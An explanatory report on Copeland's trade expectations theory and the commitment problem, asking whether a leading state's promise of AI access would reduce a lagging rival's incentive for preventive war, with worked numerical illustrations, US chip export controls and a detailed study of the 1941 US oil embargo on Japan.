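# Trade expectations theory and AI access: would promised access make a lagging state less likely to start a war?

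## What trade expectations theory says, and the question AI raises for it

Trade expectations theory explains why trade between great powers sometimes keeps the peace and sometimes helps cause a war. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, proposed it in a 1996 article in the journal *International Security* and developed it in a 2015 book, *Economic Interdependence and War*. He argues that a state that depends on trade with another will stay peaceful while its leaders expect the trade to last, but become more willing to fight if they expect the other side to cut it off. Artificial intelligence is a new case for the theory. If the state ahead in AI promised its rival lasting access to the technology, would the rival have less reason to start a war?

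No great power has yet gone to war over AI that it expected to gain or lose, so nobody can answer that question from experience. Any answer has to draw on Copeland's theory, which he tested on great-power crises and wars between 1790 and 1991, on research into why states fight when a deal would leave both better off, and on a few years of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

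### Two older views of trade and war

Copeland was entering a long debate between two schools of international relations. The liberal school holds that trade makes war expensive. Countries that fight each other usually stop trading, so each loses what it was earning from the trade. Economists call this forgone gain an opportunity cost. The more valuable the trade, the higher that cost, and the stronger the reason to settle a dispute some other way.

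Realists start from the premise that no authority above states can protect them. A country that buys its oil from a rival has given the rival a way to hurt it. In *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), a review essay on Copeland's book, Jack Snyder describes the realist view that interdependence makes states vulnerable, and that a state may try to end this vulnerability by seizing the resources and markets it needs.

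Snyder thinks there is considerable evidence for both positions, which is why the quarrel has lasted. The simple liberal view has done badly in some statistical tests. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found that extensive economic ties went with more militarised disputes between states but had no influence on whether they went to war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more recent problem for the liberal view. An article in War on the Rocks points out that trade volumes alone did not stop the invasion, and that Russia afterwards redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. But the United States and China are a problem for realists, because they kept expanding their trade for decades after 1985 without falling into the kind of hostility that marked the Cold War.

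### Copeland's answer

Copeland thinks liberals and realists are both partly right, and that expectations about future trade determine whether dependence restrains a state or pushes it towards war. He counts two things in a state's dependence. The first is what the state gains by trading, which is all that liberals count. The second, which worries realists, is what he calls the cost of adjustment. An economy that has specialised around foreign supplies and then loses them falls below the level it had before it began to trade, at least for some years. Leaders who expect the trade to continue have gains to protect and good reason to behave moderately. Leaders who expect a cut-off foresee a fall in economic strength followed by a fall in military strength, and war can begin to look like the lesser evil. In numerical form, the comparison depends on how probable they think it is that the trade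 will last.

The current volume of trade can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of war. Copeland gives two examples in his reply to reviewers of his book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). Germany traded heavily between 1900 and 1914, but its leaders had grounds to think that other powers were preparing to shut them out. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little between 1972 and 1974, but the prospect of more trade gave them a reason to get along.

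Like most writers in his field, Copeland treats a state as a single actor that forms expectations and makes choices. He assumes that its leaders care only about national security, reason well from the information they have, and give the distant future as much weight as the present. He makes these assumptions to isolate the effect of expectations, not because he thinks they fit every real leader, and he relaxes them when a case requires it.

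The theory concerns two states that depend unequally on their trade. State Y depends on it more and usually gets the larger relative gain. State X could do without it more easily, so X can threaten to end it. Richard Maass, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, asks why X would trade at all. He argues that X gives up relative power for leverage it can use only by coercing Y later, when Y has grown and can better resist. Copeland replies that the trade secures Y's cooperation in the meantime, which greatly benefits X's security, and that Y may never overtake X, because its growth has other sources and may slow. His example is American trade with China from 1985 to 2010. A state that considered sharing AI with a rival would face the same risk.

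Expectations can worsen for reasons that neither state controls, such as a quarrel involving a third country, or for reasons inside X. In a review of Copeland's later book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, the Independent Institute describes how Y's confidence in future trade falls when X appears to be growing less rational, or more interested in glory than in security. Y then takes a harder line, and relations deteriorate. Copeland calls this a trade-security spiral, in which each side's steps to secure its supplies lead the other to expect a cut-off. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) says a dependent power needs a policy mild enough to keep its suppliers' trust and forces strong enough to deter them from cutting it off. Japan was in this position in the 1930s, and he thinks China's leaders face something similar.

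According to a summary of the later book quoted in City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy*, states lean towards softer policies when they expect trade both to stay strong and to add to their long-term economic power. Trade that lasted but left a country falling steadily behind would meet only the first condition.

Scholars disagree about how new the theory is. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer in the roundtable from McAllister and colleagues, regards it as the liberal argument done properly. In his view, a state that goes to war loses the future value of its trade, and scholars used present trade only as a convenient proxy for that value. Copeland answers that the proxy fails in just the cases that matter, where trade is high and leaders expect to lose it, and that liberals leave out the cost of adjustment. Maass considers the theory realism under another name. More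 important for AI than the label is Fordham's objection that Copeland focuses mostly on the dependent state, although the other state also affects whether a war begins. The other state could use its leverage to press for concessions, and that pressure could itself lead to fighting.

### Preventive war and the commitment problem

The wars Copeland has in mind are mostly preventive, meaning that a state starts them because its leaders think fighting later, from a weaker position, would be worse. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example, since its aim was to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons.

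Preemptive war differs from preventive war, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. A state preempts when striking first brings a large advantage and its leaders fear that the other side will otherwise strike first. That fear usually concerns the next few days, whereas the fear behind a preventive war usually concerns the next few years. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, attributes preventive war to an expected shift in the distribution of power and preemptive war to the advantage of attacking first.

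Preventive war is hard to explain because fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. A state whose power is growing should also be willing to make concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. Fearon explains why such bargains fail by what he calls the commitment problem. A state cannot bind itself to keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it, and no higher authority can enforce the promise.

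Fearon's example comes from 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military power and what Russia would do with it in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary's own stability was at stake. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to remove the temptation to attack it early. But a stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder Balkan policy that Austria would have had to accept. Russia would have had every reason to do so, whatever it had originally intended, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon does not think this reasoning produced the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

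None of this depends on German leaders having expected a Russian invasion. On Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. A trade cut-off poses a similar threat in Copeland's theory, where leaders go to war to avoid a decline that would leave their country at others' mercy.

Powell works out when the problem becomes severe. In his model, two states divide some benefit every year, and one of them is about to become much stronger. To keep the peace, the rising state has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting now. It can give up all of this year's benefit and promise a share of later years' benefits, but the rival will believe only part of that promise, because the rising state will never settle for less than it could by then take by force. This year's benefit and the believable part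 of the promise are enough if power shifts slowly, but if the shift is large and fast they fall short, and the rival does better to fight now.

Fearon notes that the problem eases if the rising state can reliably transfer some of the sources of its new strength to the other side. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were supposed to let others make compensating gains, and he reads this custom as a way of making preventive war less tempting. But it is hard to make such a transfer reliable. A promise to keep trading has the same problem as a promise to behave well in the Balkans, because nothing forces the state that makes it to keep it. Much of what Copeland means by trade expectations is a dependent state's guess about whether its supplier will keep such a promise.

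### The leading state and the lagging state

In this report, the leading state is the one that is ahead in AI and can grant or withhold access to it, and the lagging state is the rival behind it. The usual example is the United States and China. AI access means using another state's AI chips, rented computing, hosted models, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), or products that rely on any of these.

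Copeland applied his theory to this pair himself in the essay of August 2022. He wrote that China's whole ability to catch up with the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, including the most advanced ones that it needed for AI, much as Japan's position had once depended on oil that the Americans and the British controlled. If Chinese officials came to suspect that Washington would cut off the chips, they might decide to take the island first. He advised the Biden administration to reassure Beijing that chips from Taiwan would keep coming, even if the machines for making them did not. That October the administration instead announced export controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls left China with few places to buy advanced chips abroad, according to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025). *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) traces the wider effort from the first Trump administration's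 restrictions on particular firms, notably Huawei, to early signs of a further expansion under the second.

A shortage of chips for phones and cars would matter to any modern economy, but AI raises the stakes because of what people expect it to become. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Some writers believe that the first state to build it could win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Lawfare reports a milder and more common belief, that whichever country develops the better technology could gain decisive economic and military advantages over the other. In Powell's terms, a decisive strategic advantage would be about the largest possible shift in power, and if it came quickly, it would also be the hardest to bargain over.

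Estimates of the danger differ. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state gets there. It calls this war "pre-emptive", though a war started to forestall a rival's future lead is preventive in the sense above. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If that is right, the leading state is more likely to attack, and promising access to the lagging state would address the smaller danger. Both works rely on models and scenarios because there has been no war of this kind to test them against.

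For the lagging state, the theory supports two opposite answers. One is that access makes war less likely. Leaders who expect to keep using the other side's AI share in the growth it brings, so they have less reason to fear a future in which they must take whatever terms the leading state offers. They would also lose that access if they attacked. Lasting access would then resemble Fearon's transfer of the sources of strength. People have long made a related argument about Taiwan, whose chip industry is supposed to act as a "silicon shield" because an attack would interrupt supplies that China also needs. Lawfare raises the possibility that cutting China off from those chips is changing this.

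On the other answer, access that the supplier can end at will is a cause for alarm because it leaves the lagging state exposed, and more so as its firms and armed forces build around the foreign supply. Its leaders would not need to be unusually suspicious to expect a cutoff. In Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how governments have learned to turn control points in the world economy into weapons. The leading state might make its promise sincerely and still have more to gain by breaking it once its lead grew, as Russia would have in the Balkans. If the lagging state's leaders foresaw this, they might prefer to fight early, before the dependence deepened.

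## How expected access enters a state's choice between peace and war

Copeland (1996), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, starts with a state whose economy would produce 100 units a year without trade. Open trade with a partner would raise that to 110, but the state would first have to specialise, building its factories and transport around imported goods and no longer making some things for itself. If the partner then ended the trade, much of that investment would be useless and output would fall to 85. Measured from 100, the gain from trade is 10 and the cost of adjustment is 15. The state's dependence is their sum, 25.

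In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Copeland also gives figures for state Y's partner, state X. It too starts at 100, gains 7 from trade, and would drop to 95 if the trade stopped, so its dependence is 12. State Y is more dependent, at 25.

Y's dependence on X rises with the fit between their economies and with Y's need for goods, such as oil, that it cannot produce at home. It falls if Y has other suppliers it can reach. If X can blockade Y as well as stop its own sales, Y has no alternatives.

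### The value of trading

Dependence measures how much Y has at stake. To judge whether trading is a good bet, Y's leaders also need an estimate of how likely the trade is to last, which is p. Copeland puts the expected value of trade close to the full gain when leaders are confident, close to the full cost when they expect a cut-off, and somewhere in between otherwise. The simplest way to write this is as an average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

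Expected value of trading = 110p + 85(1 − p) = 85 + 25p

The 25 in the formula is Y's dependence. If p falls by ten percentage points, Y's prospects worsen by 2.5 units and X's by only 1.2.

Staying out of trade is worth 100, so trading is better when 85 + 25p is greater than 100, that is, when p is above 0.6. In general, the threshold is the cost of adjustment divided by dependence, here 15/25. Leaders who thought the trade had an even chance of lasting would do better not to specialise, even though they would start to gain from it at once.

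The formula does not include today's trade. Y could be producing 110 this year and still expect a future worth only 87.5 if its leaders put p at 0.1.

### Adding the option of war

Once Y has specialised, it cannot return to 100 simply by deciding to. It can keep trading and hope that trade continues, or it can fight. Copeland makes the value of fighting depend on relative power, since a stronger state is more likely to win and loses less in doing so. Between near-equals, he expects war to have little or negative value. His article gives no figure for this value, so the figures used here are only illustrative.

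Suppose that war now would be worth 95 to Y, after allowing for its costs and the chance of defeat, but only 80 after a cut-off, because Y would then be fighting without the imports that its army and factories run on. If Y waits and X does cut it off, Y will accept 85 rather than fight for 80. Waiting is therefore worth 85 + 25p, compared with 95 for fighting now, so Y does better to strike early when p is below 0.4.

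If Y had never traded, it would have 100 and would not give that up for a war worth 95. Once Y has specialised for trade, it attacks when p is below 0.4 because its leaders expect peace to be worse than war, even though war leaves Y worse off than if it had never traded. When p is between 0.4 and 0.6, Y's leaders have reason to regret specialising, but waiting is still better than war.

All this depends on war being worth less to Y after a cut-off. If it were still worth 95, Y could wait, keep 110 if the trade lasted, and fight on the same terms if it did not. Waiting would then be worth 95 + 15p, which is more than 95 unless a cut-off is certain. The table shows this case, the original one and one in between, with war now worth 95 in all three.

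| Value of war after a cut-off | What Y does if X cuts it off | Value of waiting | Y strikes early if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Accepts 85 | 85 + 25p | 0.40 |
| 90 | Fights | 90 + 20p | 0.25 |
| 95 | Fights | 95 + 15p | Never |

So in this illustration Y starts an early war only if p is low and the window is closing, meaning that Y's chances in a war get worse if it waits. If the window stays open and war is still worth 95 after a cut-off, Y has no reason to attack beforehand, but it will attack when the cut-off comes, because 95 is better than 85. Japan, which went to war months after losing American oil in 1941, is closer to the middle row of the table than to the first.

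Stockpiles and warning time help a state keep the option of acting later. A state with two years of fuel in storage, or one that could see a cut-off coming in time to act first, therefore loses less by waiting than a state whose supplies could stop overnight.

The more a state depends on trade, the more p affects its choice between peace and war, in both directions. Suppose Y had specialised twice as heavily, so that it would produce 120 with trade and only 70 after a cut-off. The threshold for taking up trade would still be 0.6 (30/50). But the threshold for an early war would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, provided war was worth 95 now and no more than 70 after the cut-off. At a p of 0.9, the heavier specialisation raises the expected value of peace from 107.5 to 115, which gives Y a stronger reason to keep the peace. At 0.45, it lowers that value from 96.25 to 92.5, which is less than the 95 that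 war is worth, so Y goes to war when it otherwise would not.

Expectations matter much less when one side is far stronger. If Y could conquer X with few losses and war was worth 115, Y would attack whatever the value of p. Copeland therefore tests his theory on long wars between great powers, where losses are heavy.

The illustration also assumes that trade makes up a large share of the economy, but trade between most pairs of countries makes up a much smaller share. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, reports that fewer than four per cent of pairs of states since the Second World War traded enough with each other that losing the trade would fundamentally change how damaging a war would be. Realists would answer that the value of trade is the wrong measure for some goods. Oil may be a small part of a country's import bill, but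 most modern economies would collapse without it. Advanced AI chips may turn out to be similar.

### What changes the estimate

Y can try to raise p by offering political or military concessions in return for a firmer commitment to trade. Copeland thinks some concession would always work, but it may be one that Y cannot accept. In his extreme example, X will trade only if Y disarms and lets X's army occupy it. No government would agree to that, and if X will not lower its demand, Y's leaders have to treat their pessimism about trade as fixed. They therefore try to judge how reasonable X is likely to be in future and what it will demand in return for trade.

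In the 2015 book, Copeland lists six developments that can change X's willingness to go on trading. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, set them out in a review:

1. Y's relations with other great powers. X may come to think that Y has designs on one of them.
2. Unrest in a smaller state that both X and Y need, which leads X to intervene there.
3. A move by another great power against a third country, which forces X to respond.
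4. X's fear of Y's economic growth, whether the growth comes from the trade or from Y's own dynamism.
5. The exhaustion of X's raw materials, which sends X looking for supplies elsewhere.
6. A legislature in X that will not accept the executive's economic policy.

Few of these require X to be hostile to Y at the outset. A supplier may stop exporting iron because it needs the iron to rearm against another state. The legislature is a problem because the leaders who make a promise may lose the power to keep it. Copeland's example is the détente of the early 1970s. In 1972 Soviet leaders thought Nixon and Kissinger firmly controlled American policy and could deliver the increase in trade they were offering. Two years later, after Watergate, Congress had reasserted itself and the Soviets could no longer expect that trade at a price they thought reasonable.

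Fear of the buyer's growth is a harder problem for the theory because successful trade can cause it. As Y gains more from the arrangement, X has more reason to reconsider it. According to Copeland, German leaders before 1914 had good reason to expect Britain to close its empire to German goods because German industry was competing too well.

Worries of this kind can start a trade-security spiral, which Hu (2021) describes in *贸易预期与大国冲突前景*, a review of Copeland's book from Peking University. A state sends forces abroad to protect its commerce. Other states see this as aggression and restrict trade with it, which gives it more reason to rely on force. Y also judges from X's trade policy whether its supplies will last, while X judges from Y's foreign policy whether Y is the kind of state it should supply.

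Using the numbers above, suppose that Y starts with p at 0.7, which makes its future worth 102.5. X grows uneasy about Y's navy and restricts a few exports. Y's leaders lower p to 0.5, which makes the future worth 97.5, and they order more ships. X takes the ships as proof that it was right and restricts more exports. Y's leaders lower p to 0.35, which makes the future worth 93.75, so war, worth 95, now looks better. Neither government wanted war at the start, and each could defend every step it took as a precaution.

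Leaders who understand this have a reason to hold back before it starts, and X can build a reputation as a reliable supplier. Responsible Statecraft describes the resulting tension in Copeland's account: a great power needs to widen its economic sphere but wants to avoid a spiral that would restrict its access to vital markets. Good intentions on both sides may not be enough, because, as Hu stresses, a government also has to guess what the other side's next leaders will be like and whether a third country that both rely on will stay stable.

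### Assumptions and the problem of time

The calculation relies on Copeland's assumption that leaders are rational and put security first. It also assumes they are neutral about risk, so the formula can use a probability-weighted average of 110 and 85. Cautious leaders would want a p well above 0.6 before they specialised. Benjamin Fordham points out in the roundtable that leaders' attitudes to risk and the rate at which they discount future gains are certain to affect how much they value trade.

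Leaders in Copeland's theory do not discount the future. Patrick Shea, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks this leaves a gap, because it is hard to say when declining prospects should lead to war if a loss expected in a hundred years counts as much as one expected next year. Copeland replies that he can consider time horizons in particular cases. For example, leaders with short horizons might rush into a preventive war too soon.

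Shea's second objection, which changes the arithmetic more than the first, is that a state that has lost its trade can rebuild the industries it gave up, so the fall to 85 is temporary. Suppose that Y's output is 15 below its old level in the first year after a cut-off, 12 below in the second, and so on until it is back at 100 in the sixth. The total loss is 45. Trade that lasts adds 10 every year. Over five years, trading is the better choice if p is above 0.47, and over twenty years if it is above 0.18. Leaders who look far ahead, as Copeland assumes they do, should worry less about a temporary loss and be less ready to fight to avoid it.

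Copeland answers that relative position is what counts. Y may get back to 100 in five years, but that "means little" if X has meanwhile grown to 120 and two neighbouring states to 130 and 115. On his figures, Y would be further behind X after its recovery, with 83 per cent of X's output (100 to X's 120), than straight after the cut-off, when it has 89 per cent (85 to 95).

I think this reply works only if Y never makes up the lost growth, or if its rivals can exploit its weakness while it rebuilds.

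The figures are hypothetical, and a state that recovered and then grew faster than the others would be evidence for Shea's argument. Losing five years sets a state back further when its rivals are advancing quickly, so the pace of the technology or industry matters a great deal.

The earlier thresholds also change if Y's leaders care only about their position relative to X. Y is 3 units ahead of X while trade lasts (110 to 107) and 10 behind after a cut-off (85 to 95), so trade is worth starting only if the probability that it will last is above 10/13, or about 0.77. By the same measure, X has a reason to end the trade at any time, since doing so would turn a deficit of 3 into a lead of 10.

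Gartzke objects that if two realist governments foresee the same future, the one that stands to lose ground will dislike the trade, and looking ahead does not solve that problem. Copeland answers, as he did to Richard Maass, that trade secures Y's cooperation. That is enough only if X values the cooperation more than the lead it gives up.

Gartzke also argues that if leaders act on what they expect, the theory is about beliefs, and that Copeland says too little about where those beliefs come from. Hu makes a related criticism of how Copeland measures expectations. Copeland's case studies use documents to describe leaders as optimistic or pessimistic, but he doesn't place them on the scale between full gain and full cost or say how pessimistic they must be before they fight. Copeland defends the documents as the best evidence available, because most of the leaders he studies are dead and the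 living ones would refuse to be surveyed about their expectations. The thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 help show how the parts of the argument fit together, but nobody could look up a government's p and compare it with them.

### A formal model of import dependence

The illustration assumed a closing window. In *Growth, Import Dependence, and War* (2018), the economists Bonfatti and O'Rourke explain how one could arise. They extend Powell's model of two states that divide a benefit every year. One state is the leader and the other, the follower, is growing faster. They add that the follower needs more and more imported raw materials as it industrialises, and that the leader may be able to blockade those imports if war breaks out.

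Without the blockade, and if the losses from war are small enough, the follower never attacks, because its position improves with time. The leader may attack if the follower is catching up quickly, because of the commitment problem.

With the blockade, either state may attack. Growth gives the follower a larger economy to fight with, but each year a blockade would also hurt it more. If its dependence on imports rises fast enough relative to its growth, it becomes militarily weaker as it gets richer, and it has a reason to strike before it declines further. It may also strike when its relative power is steady, if the harm a wartime blockade would do to its consumers is rising sharply. If the follower's growth far outpaces its growing need for imports, the leader again has a reason to attack.

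The follower can also try to escape its dependence by seizing a region that has the raw materials. In some cases it does so knowing that the leader will respond with war, although the two would otherwise have stayed at peace. The leader then attacks first in the larger war, but Bonfatti and O'Rourke attribute the war to the follower's dependence and the leader's power to blockade.

Copeland is concerned about a supplier that stops selling in peacetime, whereas Bonfatti and O'Rourke are concerned about a blockade during a war. The follower in their model can therefore decide to fight even if it expects peacetime trade to continue, because it expects to be weaker in every later dispute and to get a smaller share. Low trade expectations and a closing window were both necessary in the illustration, but in this model a closing window can be enough. A high level of dependence does not lead the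 follower to attack unless that dependence is increasing. Bonfatti and O'Rourke see their contribution as a formal analysis in which the model determines expectations about trade, whereas Copeland takes them as given.

They rely on short histories of the two world wars, because wars between leading powers are too rare for statistical tests, and they say that their mechanism was one factor among many. Their model has two unified, rational states and one thing to fight over. Bonfatti and O'Rourke, in *Growth, import dependence and war*, a short piece for general readers, apply the idea to China, which relies on shipping routes such as the Strait of Malacca that the American navy can control. They suggest that China's vulnerability is a bigger worry than America's, since China may be the one that fears growing weaker with time.

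In the model, the leader may also do best to give up its ability to blockade the follower when the follower's need for imports is growing rapidly but it is not catching up too fast. This costs the leader some military power but can prevent an attack. When the follower is catching up very fast, the leader never gives up this ability, because without it the leader would choose to go to war itself and would want the blockade for that war.

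## The oil embargo on Japan in 1941

Copeland examines Japan's road to Pearl Harbor in more detail than any other case in his 2015 book. Japan's fleet and industry depended on oil bought from the United States, a rival. The United States stopped selling in July 1941. Japan's leaders spent four months trying to restore the trade, then went to war in December. They left unusually full records of what they expected and how they weighed fighting against waiting.

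### How Japan lost its oil

In 1941 the United States produced more than 60 per cent of the world's petroleum and supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil imports, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its government had tried since then to build a self-sufficient economy. The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) records that the attempt had failed because Japan had relied so heavily on foreign economies, above all those of Britain and the United States.

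Japan had been building up an oil reserve since the early 1930s. Donovan's *Oil Logistics in the Pacific War* puts it at 50 million barrels in September 1941, when the navy was burning 2,900 barrels an hour, or about 2.1 million a month. At that rate the navy alone would have emptied the reserve in two years, and the army and industry needed oil too.

The United States restricted trade with Japan in stages. In January 1940 it ended its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan. In July and October 1940, as Japan pushed into northern French Indochina, the United States stopped exports of aviation fuel, iron and scrap steel. Japan had meanwhile signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy, and it turned to the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) for more oil, but the Dutch would not promise any. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar account from the Japanese side,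 the Dutch distrusted Japan's expansion and saw their only hope of survival in a British victory over Germany, Japan's new ally.

The talks with the Dutch broke down on 17 June 1941. Three days later the United States stopped shipping petroleum from its Atlantic and Gulf ports to any country outside the Western Hemisphere. It did so because of a fuel shortage on its own east coast, but the Japanese saw it as the loss of another source. On 2 July, Japan's ministers and commanders met in the Emperor's presence at an Imperial Conference and decided to occupy southern Indochina as well. They hoped this would frighten the Dutch into selling. Donovan reports that they put the chance of American economic sanctions below 50 per cent, since sanctions might provoke a war for which the United States was not ready.

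The US Army historian Louis Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War* that on 24 July President Roosevelt offered to guarantee Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if it left the country neutral. Japanese troops went in the next day. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, which left Japan without dollars to buy oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies followed, and Japan lost about 90 per cent of its yearly supply.

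Roosevelt had not intended a complete oil embargo. He feared it would drive Japan to seize the East Indies and draw the United States into a Pacific war too early. His order allowed Japan to apply for export licences, but hard-line officials approved none. After Roosevelt met Churchill in the Atlantic in August, he made the embargo permanent, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Path Through the Soviet Union and China to Pearl Harbor*.

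### Four months of deadlines

Japan's ambassador, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, had been talking with the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, since the spring. In August the Japanese prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, proposed to meet Roosevelt in person. The Americans answered that the two governments would have to settle their main disputes first. The largest was over China, where the United States wanted Japan to withdraw completely. Konoe's army minister, Hideki Tojo, took the answer to mean that the Americans would never accept Japan's terms.

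On 6 September another Imperial Conference agreed to go on negotiating while the army and navy prepared for war. Japan would "forthwith decide upon war against America" if diplomacy offered no prospect of success by early October, according to the translation in *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*. Morton notes that Tojo understood this as a decision for war and that Konoe apparently did not.

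Early October passed without a settlement. According to JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records, the foreign minister told his colleagues at a meeting on 12 October that there was still room for agreement. Konoe wanted to make concessions on the troops in China, but Tojo refused, and Konoe resigned on 16 October. Tojo succeeded him, and the Emperor instructed him to reconsider Japan's policy without regard to the September decision.

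His government did reconsider, and on 5 November it approved two last offers. Under Proposal A, Japan would withdraw from China after a peace treaty but keep troops in some areas for about twenty-five years. Hull rejected this as too indefinite. Proposal B, which Nomura presented on 20 November, was narrower. Japan would leave southern Indochina at once, and the United States would resume trade, supply oil and stay out of Japan's dealings with China. Hull thought accepting it would be "virtually a surrender".

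American commanders wanted time to reinforce the Philippines and urged Hull to find a temporary agreement, and officials drafted several versions. China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested bitterly, and Churchill supported him. Hull doubted that Japan would accept and decided that the slim chance was not worth the damage to Chinese morale. Roosevelt agreed, and the American reply of 26 November did not include a temporary agreement. By the time the reply reached Tokyo, the carriers bound for Pearl Harbor had already sailed, though the navy would have recalled them if the two countries had reached a settlement. On 27 November Japan's leaders concluded that war was inevitable, and on 1 December they formally decided to go to war.

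### Why Japan's leaders would not wait

At first the loss of oil gave some Japanese leaders a reason to settle. Soon after the freeze, Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had only enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time. He advised dropping the pact with Germany and reaching an agreement with the Americans.

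By September, Nagano was using the same shortage to argue for a deadline. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, he warned that oil was "being depleted day by day" and that American forces would be hard to oppose by the second half of 1942. He admitted that Japan could neither conquer the United States nor break its will to fight, and he still wanted to avoid war if possible. But if war had to come, he did not want Japan to fight it later on much worse terms. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the Planning Board, expected the blockade to make Japan collapse within two years.

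In late October Tojo's government compared going to war at once with waiting until March 1942. *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* lists the considerations. March looked better diplomatically, because the participants expected the Soviet Union to be weaker by then and Britain to be busy elsewhere. Militarily, they thought that waiting would make an offensive impossible. Allied air strength in the region had grown by just over 10 per cent in two months, and about 4,000 more soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya every month. Eleven new air bases there would be ready early in the new year. By spring the Soviet Union might also be able to attack from the north. They decided to go to war by early December at the latest.

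Donovan thinks that the fuel reserve decided the date. Allowing for the time needed to get the wells working again, Japanese planners had calculated that Japan would run out of oil in about eighteen months unless it held the southern oilfields by March. The October study gives more prominence to Allied reinforcements, though its section on supplies has not survived. Both explanations can be right, because the shrinking reserve ruled out a long wait, while the reinforcements, and a monsoon that would make landings harder after December, ruled out a short one.

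On 30 November Konoe, now out of office, asked why Japan could not carry on "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo answered that this would end in "gradual impoverishment". In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Copeland applies his argument about relative position to Japan. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union had their own oil and would have kept growing until they overtook Japan in regional military power.

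### Roosevelt and the Soviet Union

Japan's decision to go to war fits trade expectations theory fairly easily. Its leaders lost hope of getting the oil back and chose to fight while they could. It is harder to see why Roosevelt, who wanted to avoid a Pacific war, kept the oil shut off.

Copeland argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place to protect the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded on 22 June 1941. In Copeland's account, if Roosevelt had restored the oil, Japan would have used it to attack the Soviet Union from the east, and Soviet forces would have had to fight on two fronts just when the Allies needed them to stop Hitler. Copeland says Roosevelt knew that the sanctions would lead Japan to move south instead.

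On this reading, Japan had a commitment problem of its own. Richard Maass quotes Copeland's finding that the talks failed because Japan would not commit to leaving Russia alone. Such a commitment might not have been credible. Japan signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union in April 1941, but by the end of June Yosuke Matsuoka, the foreign minister who had signed it, was arguing for an attack on the Soviet Union.

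There is good evidence that the danger of a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union was real. Japanese planners estimated in October that the Soviet Far Eastern army had sent more than 11 divisions, 1,000 tanks and 1,200 aircraft west since the spring. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, told his fleet commanders that month that there was "a strong possibility" of war between Japan and Russia. Over the summer Soviet officials had asked Roosevelt's envoy, Harry Hopkins, for a public American promise to fight Japan if it attacked them. Hopkins could not give one, but according to the National WWII Museum, Washington, London and Moscow all wanted to keep China in the war to tie down the Japanese.

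The evidence that this danger decided American policy is weaker. The Imperial Conference rejected Matsuoka's plan on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze. In July Roosevelt wanted to avoid a complete embargo because it might send Japan south, so any intention to draw Japan south must have formed later. In Morton's account, Hull and Roosevelt gave up the temporary agreement in November mainly because of its effect on China. Concern for China overlapped with concern for the Soviet Union, since a Chinese collapse would have freed Japanese troops for Siberia. But Morton can explain the American refusal without making the Soviet Union as central as Copeland does.

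### Was war coming anyway?

In the roundtable, Patrick Shea argues that if leaders fight because they expect to lose their trade, Japan should have attacked before the embargo, or even before world trade shrank in the early 1930s. Instead, he says, it attacked after the trade had gone, when it had no further change to expect. Copeland replies that Japan had no reason for pessimism in the 1920s, when trade was recovering and nobody foresaw the collapse. He adds that governments try diplomacy after a cut in trade because they want to avoid a trade-security spiral. Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy in 1941 and moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent.

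This is convincing for the months after July. The oil had stopped, and Japanese leaders thought it less and less likely to start again as the Americans turned down one offer after another. It is less convincing for the 1930s. Copeland himself cites the American tariff of 1930 as a measure that would have made Japan pessimistic about future trade, but Japan did not attack the United States for another eleven years. If diplomacy can explain a delay of any length, the theory is not much help in predicting when a war will start.

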